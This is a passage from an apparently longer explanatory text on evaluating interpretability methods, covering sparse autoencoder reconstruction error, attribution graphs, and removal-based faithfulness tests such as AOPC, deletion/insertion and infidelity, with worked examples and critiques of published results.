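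Explained variance can stay high while the model's predictions deteriorate. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Explained variance was substantial throughout the network, apart from a low value for the larger autoencoder at one attention layer. But when reconstructions replaced the model's main activations, performance held up well in the first two layers, fell markedly in layers 2 to 4 (counting from 0), and gradually improved in later layers. Allowing 160 active features instead of 80 had little effect on explained variance but generally improved the model's performance.

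Squared error weights errors in every direction equally, but later layers may respond strongly to some directions and not at all to others. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured how such errors affect Llama-3-8B's predictions. They replaced the activations at one layer with a reconstruction and compared the new predictions with the originals. The model's original loss was 5.3 bits per token.

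| Layer with reconstruction | Loss (bits) | Same top token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18.1% |
| 24 | 7.9 | 46.6% |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67.0% |

At layer 30, the reconstruction raises the loss by only 0.9 bits. The loss recovered is 0.92 if the baseline is a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which has a loss of 17.0 bits. But the model's top-ranked token changes a third of the time. So an average over many tokens can look good even if the reconstruction often changes the particular prediction that someone wants to explain.

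Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tracked the mismatch from layer to layer. Errors introduced at early layers grew sharply within one or two layers, while errors at late layers started smaller and hardly grew. This pattern isn't general, since the differences between layers were much weaker in GPT-2 Small. They also kept only the 64 strongest features per token, whether or not the autoencoder had been trained that way, which may have caused some of the error.

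The residual of a sparse autoencoder can contain concepts as well as noise. O'Neill and colleagues test for this by trying to predict the residual from the activations with a linear formula. If they succeed, the autoencoder has probably missed features. They also cite an earlier study in which Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. An explanation of an answer about one of the missing boroughs would have to leave part of the evidence in the residual.

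### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't identify the features that the model uses. Suppose an activation has two entries, both equal to 1. It could be the sum of a feature that points along the first axis and another along the second, or it could be a single feature that points diagonally between them. Both descriptions rebuild the activation exactly, and the diagonal one is sparser.

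In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders that reconstruct activations well also recover the directions used to generate them. They generated artificial activations with 100 entries from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43%.

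The type of autoencoder mattered even more when all directions were equally common. The best type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about two thirds of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. An autoencoder can therefore explain that much of the variance while finding almost none of the true features.

No such answer key exists for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones. In one version, they gave each feature a random direction and let training move it only a limited distance. On Gemma-2-2B, one such autoencoder explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for the fully trained version. The restricted autoencoders also came close on three other common tests:

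| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, rated by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts in the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The result is a little less damaging than it first appears, because the limited movement still allows considerable learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a turn of that size can bring a feature much closer to a useful direction. When the directions couldn't move at all, explained variance fell to 58%, and the score for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62.

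Another warning sign, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, is that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn substantially different features when they start from different random points. If two of them preserve the output equally well, the preserved output is no reason to prefer one set of features over the other.

### A certificate for reconstructions

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal went beyond measurement and derived a statistical guarantee. They first collect the features that are active on a separate body of text, and then allow the reconstruction to use only features from this pool. Their bound has the form

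original loss ≤ reconstruction loss + average change in loss + Δ × mismatch rate + sampling margin

The original loss on the left is the model's expected loss on new text. The first three terms on the right come from a test sample. The average change is the absolute difference between the loss with and without the full reconstruction, averaged over the test sequences. The mismatch rate is the fraction of test sequences that need a feature from outside the pool, and Δ is the width of the range of possible losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The margin allows for the sample's limited size and shrinks as the sample grows.

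The bound holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, if the test sequences are independent draws from the same kind of text the guarantee covers, and if the model, the autoencoder and the pool are fixed before the draw. The loss must also have a maximum, which an ordinary loss lacks because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore mix the model's probabilities half and half with a uniform guess. All their losses, including those in the Llama table above, are losses of this mixture.

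A certificate is informative if its bound is lower than the loss of a uniform guess. The tests used GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on English web text. Even a more conservative version of the bound, which allows for every possible pool of the same size, became informative for all three models after 2,000 to 5,008 test sequences. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama-3-8B, though, the certificate could not become informative with any sample size. At layer 30 of the same model, the simpler bound was 7.9 bits with 10,000 sequences.

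Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also enlarged the pool by collecting it from eight times as much text, which reduced the mismatch rate for Llama-3-8B from 25% to 0.3%. The reconstruction loss hardly changed, so the improvement came from covering more of the features needed for new text.

The method goes through the autoencoder to test whether the reconstruction preserves enough of the original model's predictive ability to give a useful bound on its loss. It isn't needed to bound the loss itself, since Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that measuring the model directly gives a tighter bound, 5.5 bits in the same test.

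The certificate can be informative even when the reconstruction raises the loss considerably. It counts any increase in loss twice, once in the reconstruction loss and once in the average change. With a very large sample and no mismatch, it is therefore informative if the increase is less than half the distance between the original loss and that of a uniform guess. For Llama-3-8B, half of that distance is (17.0 − 5.3) / 2, or about 5.8 bits, so a reconstruction could divide the typical probability of the correct token by more than 50 and still pass. The layer 20 reconstruction passed with 450,000 sequences, although it preserved the top token only 36% of the time.

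Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their certificate to average predictive performance and exclude the meaning and causal role of individual features. For a relevance map of one particular answer, the loss and the top token on that input are more informative than the certificate.

### Error terms in attribution graphs

A residual also appears in attribution graphs, which trace influence step by step from a prompt's tokens through features inside the model to its output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed such graphs at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. The features come from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder takes the input to a block of the network and predicts the block's output, so it approximates a computation instead of reconstructing a set of activations. Replacing the model's own blocks with transcoders produces a "replacement model".

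Without the residual, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original got right but with less than 80% confidence, so easier prompts might give a higher figure. This test without the residual is missing for the face autoencoder.

To explain the model's answer to a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then add an error term for whatever each transcoder failed to reproduce. They also fix the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. The activations and output then match the original model's exactly, for the same reason as in the face example. They state that this match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

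In the graph, these error terms appear as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a reader can't trace them back. Sometimes they hide everything of interest. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for how much of the influence passes through features. As *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines them, the completeness score takes each node's incoming influence, finds the fraction that doesn't come from error nodes, and averages these fractions, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. The replacement score is the fraction of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that travels along paths without any error nodes. (This completeness score is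 unrelated to the one from 2020.)

The replacement score is usually lower than the completeness score because each additional step in a path can pass through an error node. If each node gets 80% of its input from features, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the influence remains after three steps back. On one example prompt, the graph that Ameisen and colleagues built with cross-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Cross-layer features can write directly to many later layers, which shortens the paths and probably explains much of the difference in replacement scores.

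Both scores measure coverage, and both are easy to raise. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares four transcoder designs. The design with the worst reconstruction came second on the replacement score because it had more active features, 452 per token instead of 360. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons and notes that using all of them gives a replacement score of 1.0. Neurons leave no residual, just as single pixels leave none in an image, but a graph of every neuron is hardly an explanation. The input also affects the scores. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both rose as conversations got longer, for reasons that remain unclear.

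Ameisen and colleagues went further by switching off one feature and measuring the effect on later ones. The sizes of the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They also made the same changes in the original model and in its error-corrected replacement, which had given identical outputs before the changes. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over further layers the effects differed more, and much more in size than in direction.

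## How do removal tests measure faithfulness?

Switching off a feature and measuring the effect, as Anthropic's researchers did inside a language model, also works on the input. If a map gives a region high relevance, taking that region out should lower the class score more than taking out a region with low relevance. A removal test checks this in three steps:

1. Rank the features by relevance.
2. Remove them in that order, or restore them in that order to an emptied image.
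3. Record the model's output after each step.

The tester only has to run the model and doesn't need to know in advance which features it uses. In an image, "removing" a feature means replacing it.

### From flipped pixels to noisy squares

Bach and colleagues ran an early removal test, pixel flipping, on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They scaled the pixels so that white was −1 and black was 1, and removed a pixel by multiplying it by −1. On about 2,000 images of threes and fours, a network's prediction of the correct digit dropped sharply when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, but very slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was close to zero.

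Some of the most relevant pixels were blank. A 3 differs from an 8 by the gaps on its left side, and flipping high-relevance blank pixels turned 3s into 8s.

Pixels in a photograph have no natural opposite. Bach and colleagues remark that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues therefore extended the test to image regions and to any kind of replacement. In their experiments, they divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and filled the squares with random noise, starting with the most relevant. They chose noise because they consider a region highly relevant if arbitrary changes to it lower the score.

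They replaced 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of the picture, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP maps caused the largest drops on all three. Gradient maps came last, and on one dataset they did worse than a random order.

Removal tests put gradient maps at a disadvantage because these maps describe the effect of small changes. A removal test would penalise a map of the toy classifier's weights for ranking the lower right first. That region's measurement is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing.

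### The area over the curve

Samek and colleagues summarise the recorded scores in one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For one image and L removal steps, it is

AOPC = [(f₀ − f₀) + (f₀ − f₁) + … + (f₀ − f_L)] / (L + 1)

where f₀ is the original score and f_k is the score after k removals. They then average the result over all images. A larger AOPC means that the score fell faster.

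Suppose a classifier gives an empty image a score of 0.1. Region A adds 0.4, region B adds 0.2, and regions C and D add 0.1 each, so the full image scores 0.9.

| Order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For the order A, B, C, D, the AOPC is (0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.5. For the reverse order, it is (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.3.

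Both rows start at 0.9 and end at 0.1 because both orders begin with the full image and end with the empty one. The difference in AOPC comes entirely from the order of removal. If the tester stops early, the final scores can differ too. After two steps, one order has removed A and B and the other has removed C and D, so the result also depends on which regions each order has removed.

An AOPC of 0.5 is hard to interpret by itself because the possible values depend on the image. On this image, every removal order gives an AOPC between 0.3 and 0.5, and random orders average 0.4. On an image with an original score of 0.4, even the best map could not reach 0.5. Samek and colleagues therefore report each method's AOPC relative to that of a random order.

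### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two tests that many later papers use. Deletion sets pixels to a constant value, most relevant first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most relevant first. A larger area is better for insertion, because the probability should recover quickly.

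In the example, restoring A, B, C and D in that order to the empty image gives scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Removing them in the order D, C, B, A gives the same scores in reverse. This is true of any model if both tests use the same filling, because an image with only A restored is an image with B, C and D removed. Insertion is then equivalent to removing the least relevant features first.

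Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can infer the details of a small blurred area from its surroundings. They started insertion from a blurred image, because pixels restored to a constant background can form misleading shapes with sharp edges.

Their paper also introduced a method called RISE, which makes a map by hiding random parts of the image thousands of times and recording the probability. They tested it on two image networks:

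| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |

RISE did best in every column, but it ran ResNet50 on 8,000 masked copies of each image, while LIME used 1,000. RISE also makes its maps in much the same way as the deletion test scores them.

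Insertion scores were better for ResNet50 than for VGG16, but on deletion, where lower is better, all four methods did better with VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues nonetheless write that the values are better for ResNet50, which they expected because it is the better classifier. The mixed results may arise because ResNet50 assigns higher probabilities, which would raise both curves. Either score can compare maps of the same network, but a difference between networks may have nothing to do with the maps.

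*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so the network can be trained to learn that order. Its good results on these tests are therefore partly a product of training for them, and a different test would give better evidence of faithfulness.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

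For text, researchers often select a set of words, called a rationale, instead of scoring every word. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark built from seven text datasets, defined two scores for a rationale R:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicted for the full text x. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the evidence should make the model less confident. Sufficiency should be low, because the selected words should support the prediction on their own. In the example with four regions, selecting A and B gives a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

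A rationale can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a classifier gives "horse" a score of 0.9 if the head or the body is visible, and 0.1 if neither is. The head alone has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, because the score stays at 0.9 when the head is removed and the body remains. Selecting both the head and the body raises comprehensiveness to 0.8.

To test a map with these scores, DeYoung and colleagues selected the words with the highest relevance. They either took as many words as people had marked on average in that dataset, or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They used the second method to test several ways of scoring the words in film reviews, including the network's own attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its summary of the text.

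| Scores from | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention scored best on plausibility, measured by agreement with the words that people had marked, but LIME scored best on both removal tests of faithfulness.

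The random row is needed for comparison because removing arbitrary words also lowers the probability. On a dataset of long medical articles, where the network itself performed poorly, comprehensiveness ranged only from −0.002 to 0.046 and was −0.001 for random scores, so the test could barely distinguish most of the methods from chance.

### Testing the size of the scores

AOPC, deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency use a relevance map only to rank regions or select a set of them, so they don't test whether a region with twice the relevance of another has twice the effect. Two other tests use the relevance values directly.

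Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness correlation. The tester repeatedly draws a random subset S of a fixed size, adds up the relevance of its features, replaces them with baseline values and records the drop in the output. The result is

correlation of (sum of relevance in S) with (f(x) − f(x with S replaced))

taken over the subsets. Subsets with more relevance should cause larger drops.

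Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, require the map to predict the drop itself. Their measure is

infidelity = average of [φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

where φ is the list of relevance scores and I is a random change to the input. The product φ · I multiplies each feature's relevance by the change in that feature and adds up the results. An infidelity of zero means that the map predicted every drop exactly.

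In the four-region example, the four maps below all rank A first and B second, and all have an AOPC of 0.5, a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.2. The correlation uses every pair of regions. Infidelity is computed by removing one region at a time, with I equal to 1 for the removed region and 0 for the others.

| Relevance of A, B, C, D | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
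| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| 0.2, 0, −0.1, −0.1 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.27, 0.26, 0.25, 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.012 |

The first map is exact. The second has the right proportions but the wrong scale, an error that only infidelity detects. This sensitivity to scale can unfairly penalize a map of the raw class score if the tester records probabilities instead.

The third map is the first map with 0.2 subtracted from every region's value. It wrongly shows C and D as evidence against the class, yet its correlation is perfect. Every subset has the same number of regions, so the subtraction lowers every sum by the same amount, which doesn't change the correlation. The fourth map greatly overstates C and understates A, and its correlation is much lower.

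Infidelity can give misleading scores to maps of contributions, such as those from LRP, because it multiplies each map value by I, the change in the measurement. In the toy classifier, the upper left had a measurement of 2, a weight of 3 and a contribution of 6. Setting the measurement to zero makes I equal to 2. Multiplying I by the weight gives the correct drop of 6, but multiplying it by the contribution gives 12. Yeh and colleagues warn that maps of weights and maps of contributions need separate comparisons. For contributions, a tester can avoid the problem by setting I to 1 for "removed" and 0 for "kept", as in the table.

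The best possible map under infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes. For the classifier that needs only the head or the body, removing one region at a time never lowers the classifier's score, so a map that gives both regions zero is perfect. If the tester always removes both regions together, any map whose values for the two regions add up to 0.8 is perfect.

The changes a tester makes to the input largely determine which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that several known methods are optimal for particular changes. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to single features, and Shapley values are optimal for a certain weighting of random subsets of features. When single features are set to zero, the optimal method is occlusion, which scores each feature by the drop in the model's output when that feature alone is missing.

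No map can predict every drop for the head-or-body classifier, because the head and body would each need a score of 0, but their scores would have to add up to 0.8. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves more generally that the methods it compares predict the drop for every subset of features only if the model behaves linearly. In its experiments, occlusion maps did best on single features, and their correlation with the drops declined as the subsets grew.

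### What the tester has to choose

Two papers can report the same test and still have run different experiments.

| Paper | Unit removed | Replacement | Amount removed | Output recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | Pixel | Opposite value | Increasing share of pixels | Prediction for the true class |
| Samek and colleagues | 9 × 9 square | Random noise | 15.7% of the image | Score for the predicted class |
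| Petsiuk and colleagues | Small groups of pixels | Constant or blur | Whole image | Probability of the predicted class |
| DeYoung and colleagues | Word or part of a word | None (text gets shorter) | Up to 50% of the text | Probability of the predicted class |

Removing scattered pixels may have little effect because their neighbours carry nearly the same information, so Yeh and colleagues suggest removing squares. A demonstration of Quantus, a software library for testing explanations, computes faithfulness correlation by blackening 224 random pixels out of 50,176 at a time, with 100 subsets per image. The 20 results lie between −0.22 and 0.22. With 100 subsets, a map unrelated to the model would score within about 0.2 of zero 95% of the time, and 17 of the 20 results fall in that range. The maps may be poor, or removing so few scattered pixels may have too little effect to test them.

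When a relevance map scores regions, the obvious unit to remove is a region. *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) replaces each whole region with random noise. One step may remove a large area of sky and the next a small eye, so a curve plotted against the number of steps looks different from one plotted against the fraction of pixels removed.

**Replacement rule.** How much the score drops depends on what replaces the feature. In the toy classifier, setting the lower right's measurement to zero leaves the score at 6, but replacing it with an average value of 1 would raise the score to 10.

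**Number of steps.** *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* compares two maps of a handwritten zero, one from occlusion and one from integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Removing pixels in the order given by the occlusion map changed the model's output faster at first, but the integrated gradients map overtook it after about 20 pixels. A test that stopped at ten pixels would have favored the occlusion map on this image.

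A removal test can measure the drop in a class's probability or in its raw score, and the choice can change how important a region looks. Suppose a model gives two classes scores of 10 and 2. Removing one region lowers the first class's score from 10 to 7, but its probability only falls from 0.9997 to 0.993. If removing a second region then lowers the score from 7 to 2, the probability drops to 0.5. The first region looks almost irrelevant when measured by probability, although it accounts for 3 of the 8 points lost.

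**Predicted or true class.** When VGG16 labelled a cat a bow tie, the map explained the "bow tie" score, so a removal test of that map has to record the "bow tie" score, not the "cat" score. The class must also stay fixed during the test. If the tester recorded the highest probability at each step, the curve could stay high because another class had become the most probable.

**Negative relevance.** The toy classifier's contributions were 6, 2, −2 and 0. Removing the regions in the order 6, 2, 0, −2 gives an AOPC of 5.6. If the tester ignores the signs, the −2 ties with the 2. Removing the −2 before the 2 lowers the AOPC to 4.4, even though the map is exact. Quantus warns that taking absolute values may destroy information in the explanation and affect the result.

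## How have multi-level explanations scored in removal tests?

With nested regions, the tester has more choices to make, such as which level to remove and whether to finish removing one large region before starting the next. Apicella and colleagues had to make these choices in an early removal test of region maps and latent factors. They published a first set of curves in *A general approach for Explanations in terms of Middle Level Features* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2021) and added AOPC scores in a later version.

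The later test used VGG16 on 100 random images from STL-10 and 50 from the Aberdeen face collection. Apicella and colleagues replaced regions with random noise one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and recorded the probability of the original class. LIME scored the same small regions as the nested version did.

| Explanation | AOPC, STL-10 | AOPC, Aberdeen |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.014 |
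| Flat regions | 0.598 | 0.571 |
| Nested regions | 0.732 | 0.661 |

An AOPC of 0.732 means that the probability averaged 73 percentage points below its starting value over the steps. This score is 17 times LIME's, yet the paper's conclusion calls the method's performance "comparable" to LIME's. The word is probably left over from the 2021 version, which had no AOPC tables.

Other tests by the same group found smaller differences, or at least described them more modestly. In *Explanations in terms of Hierarchically organised Middle Level Features*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues compared the two methods on photographs of birds and cars, again with the same regions for both. Their method's curves were comparable to LIME's or better in most cases.

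### Why LIME's score is so low

Poor relevance scores alone can hardly explain an AOPC of 0.042. A probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so the nested score of 0.732 implies that the average starting probability for the STL-10 images was above 0.73. If the test had replaced every region, each image would have become pure noise and lost almost all of that probability, whatever the order of removal.

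With 50 regions, the drops along LIME's curve would add up to 0.042 × 51, or about 2.1, the equivalent of just over two steps at full loss. VGG16 would have had to keep recognising the animals and vehicles until about 48 of the 50 regions were noise. Even replacing regions in a random order would almost certainly lower the score sooner. It seems more likely that the test stopped after a few steps, or that something went wrong with LIME's ranking. Apicella and colleagues don't give the number of regions or steps, so readers can't tell which.

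Comparison with a random order would help to settle this. Apicella and colleagues ran one but show it only as a curve in their figures, so the tables don't show how much of the 0.598 or 0.732 a random order would have achieved.

The face scores raise a different problem, because that classifier has only two classes, male and female. Suppose it assigns pure noise a 0.9 probability of being male. If it gave the correct class a probability near 1 for every original photograph, replacing the photographs with noise lowers that probability by about 0.1 for men and 0.9 for women. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average drop is about 0.5, whatever fixed probabilities the classifier assigns to noise.

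Both region methods scored above 0.5 on the faces. Either the sample was uneven, or partly noisy faces pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer more strongly than pure noise would. In the second case, the score partly measures how this classifier reacts to patches of noise.

### Region size can raise the score

LRP's region scores are essentially sums over pixels, so they favor large regions. If the test removes a large region first, that step replaces more of the image, and this alone can raise the AOPC.

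In a hypothetical example, a classifier's score starts at 0.9 and falls in proportion to the area replaced, regardless of location. Four regions cover 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the image. Removing them from largest to smallest gives an AOPC of 0.585, and the reverse order gives 0.315. Random orders average 0.45. Sorting the regions by size therefore produces the best ranking without any access to the classifier.

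The ranking is correct for this classifier, since larger regions affect its output more. But the high AOPC is no evidence that a relevance method has detected anything about the classifier. A tester can check for this by also removing the regions in order of size, from largest to smallest. If the relevance order doesn't score higher than the size order, the test provides little evidence about the map.

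LIME gives each region one weight, and large regions often get large weights in LIME too, so region size may have helped both methods. Nobody can tell how much of the gap region size explains without knowing how much area was removed at each step.

### Where does the gain from nesting come from?

Nested regions scored 0.134 higher than flat ones on STL-10 and 0.090 higher on Aberdeen. If both versions used the same small regions, better relevance scores can't explain the difference. Each decoder passes relevance from the pixels to those regions in the same way, and the coarser levels only add it up, apart from a constant factor. Apicella and colleagues don't say whether the flat regions matched the smallest nested ones.

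The order of removal did differ. For nested regions, the test went depth first: it took the most relevant large region, removed the small regions inside it in order of relevance, and then moved on to the next large region. Consider an image with a total score of 10, to which four small regions contribute separately:

| Large region | Small region | Contribution | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
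| A | a₁ | 6 | 10% |
| A | a₂ | 0 | 40% |
| B | b₁ | 2 | 20% |
| B | b₂ | 2 | 30% |

The next table uses these exact contributions as the relevance map. Its last column gives the average drop over the curve, plotted against the share of the image removed, with straight lines between the measured points.

| Order of removal | AOPC by steps | Average drop by area |
|---|---|---|
| Large regions: A, B | 5.3 | 5.5 |
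| Small regions by relevance: a₁, b₁, b₂, a₂ | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| Small regions depth first: a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | 6.0 | 6.8 |

Depth-first removal does worse than a plain ranking of the small regions because it removes the useless a₂ before reaching B. If contributions simply add up, no order scored by steps can beat the plain ranking, so the gain in the experiment must have another source.

One possibility is that the flat regions were larger. The first two rows describe the same exact map, yet the small regions score higher because the test can remove a₁ without also removing a₂. If the test stopped after two steps, though, the large regions would score higher. They would still score 5.3, since two steps remove the whole image, while the small ones would score only (0 + 6 + 8) / 3, or 4.7. Flat regions can thus score higher or lower than nested ones even when the relevance of every pixel stays the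 same.

Overlapping evidence could also explain higher scores. Suppose a classifier gives "horse" a score of 0.9 as long as either half of the head is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. A map gives the left half 0.35, the sky 0.25 and the right half 0.20. The plain ranking removes the sky second, so the score doesn't fall until the third step, and the AOPC is 0.2. Depth-first removal starts with the head, whose halves add up to 0.55, and removes both halves in the first two steps. The AOPC doubles to 0.4, although the map hasn't changed and still wrongly gives relevance to the sky.

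Parts of the same object often carry overlapping evidence, so this may well have happened with VGG16. The nesting would then have helped the test remove the right regions together, but that benefit would come from the grouping, not from LRP. LIME had no large regions to guide its order. A simple control would be to add up LIME's scores within the same large regions and use the same depth-first removal order.

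The 2021 version compared the levels more directly. Apicella and colleagues first removed regions at the coarsest level, then tested the finer levels using only the regions inside the most relevant coarse one. In several cases, removing a small region lowered the probability about as much as removing a large one. They argue that in those cases the small region gives the user more specific information about what mattered.

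This would be good evidence that the nested map had narrowed down the right spot if the test also showed that noise in neighbouring regions of similar size had less effect. If noise in any part of the dog lowers the probability just as much, the map hasn't narrowed down which part matters.

### Latent factors need their own baseline

The latent factors scored 0.595, almost the same as flat regions on STL-10, but Apicella and colleagues warn against comparing this score with the region scores. The table lists the latent-factor score with the STL-10 results, although the text and figures describe tests of these factors only on the Aberdeen faces.

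Their reason is that noise in one latent factor can change the whole image, while noise in one region changes only that region. A factor for hair length might also alter the forehead, the shadows and the background. The first of ten steps in a factor test could change every pixel, while the first step in a region test might change 5%. A steep fall could then reflect how much of the image changed, even if the map had picked an unimportant factor.

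The amount of noise also matters. A small change to a factor may leave the face recognisable, and a change far beyond the factor's usual range may produce something that isn't a face. Scaling the noise to how much each factor varies across the training faces would at least make the changes comparable across factors.

A random order over the same ten factors is a much better comparison than any region map, because both orders make the same kinds of changes. Apicella and colleagues plot this comparison for 50 faces. To compare factors with regions, a tester could plot the probability against the size of the change in the image, for example the mean squared difference from the original. The kinds of change would still not match, since smooth new hair and a patch of noise can change the image by the same amount.

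### ShapBPT: better on most removal tests

Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT, which computes Owen values on a tree that follows the image's colours. They ran seven experiments with 274 to 621 images each, on models including ResNet50, two vision transformers, an object detector and a hazelnut defect detector. They used insertion and deletion tests, and rescaled the model's output so that every image counted equally.

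These curves are plotted against the fraction of pixels, so removing larger regions at each step doesn't improve a method's score. Rashid and colleagues report that ShapBPT did better overall than the standard SHAP grid and the other methods, even with only 100 runs of the model. But on ResNet50, the grid scored slightly better on insertion, while ShapBPT scored better on deletion.

The second experiment replaced the network with a formula that calculated the visible share of the annotated object's pixels, so the exact contributions were known. ShapBPT beat the grid at 100, 500 and 1,000 runs, and the grid needed many more runs to reach similar scores.

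With this formula, all the scores measure nearly the same thing. If the object fills 30% of the image, a perfect map has an insertion score of 0.85 and a deletion score of 0.15, and overlaps the object perfectly. Objects usually have visible edges, and a tree based on colour finds them in few splits. The experiment shows that ShapBPT works quickly when the model depends on whole objects, which is the case it was designed for. It might not have the same advantage on a network that relies on a small patch of texture.

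Rashid and colleagues list no random order among their comparisons. The most informative random order for ShapBPT would keep its final regions and shuffle the scores among them, to separate the contribution of the Owen values from that of the tree.

Their significance tests are also weaker evidence than the tiny p-values suggest. They tested the hypothesis that all the methods had the same average score, which one very poor method is enough to reject. They also treated the scores as independent, although every method explained the same images. A paired, image-by-image comparison of ShapBPT with the grid would test the main claim directly.

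### Overlap and preference are separate results

Rashid and colleagues also measured how well the most relevant pixels overlapped with annotated objects. They used intersection over union, which divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover. ShapBPT did particularly well on this measure. In the first experiment, only Grad-CAM, which derives a coarse map from a convolutional network's internal features, came close.

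They argue that any mismatch between the objects and the model's evidence shouldn't bias these scores, since all methods face the same conditions. But the same conditions can still favor one method. A tree that follows visible edges tends to draw regions shaped like objects, whatever evidence the classifier uses.

An additional test on 100 images supports this. When Rashid and colleagues dropped colour from the rule that builds the tree, the best overlap fell by 24% and the average overlap across all thresholds fell by 13%. They report no insertion or deletion scores for this change, so the test shows that colour helps the map match objects, but not whether it makes the map more faithful.

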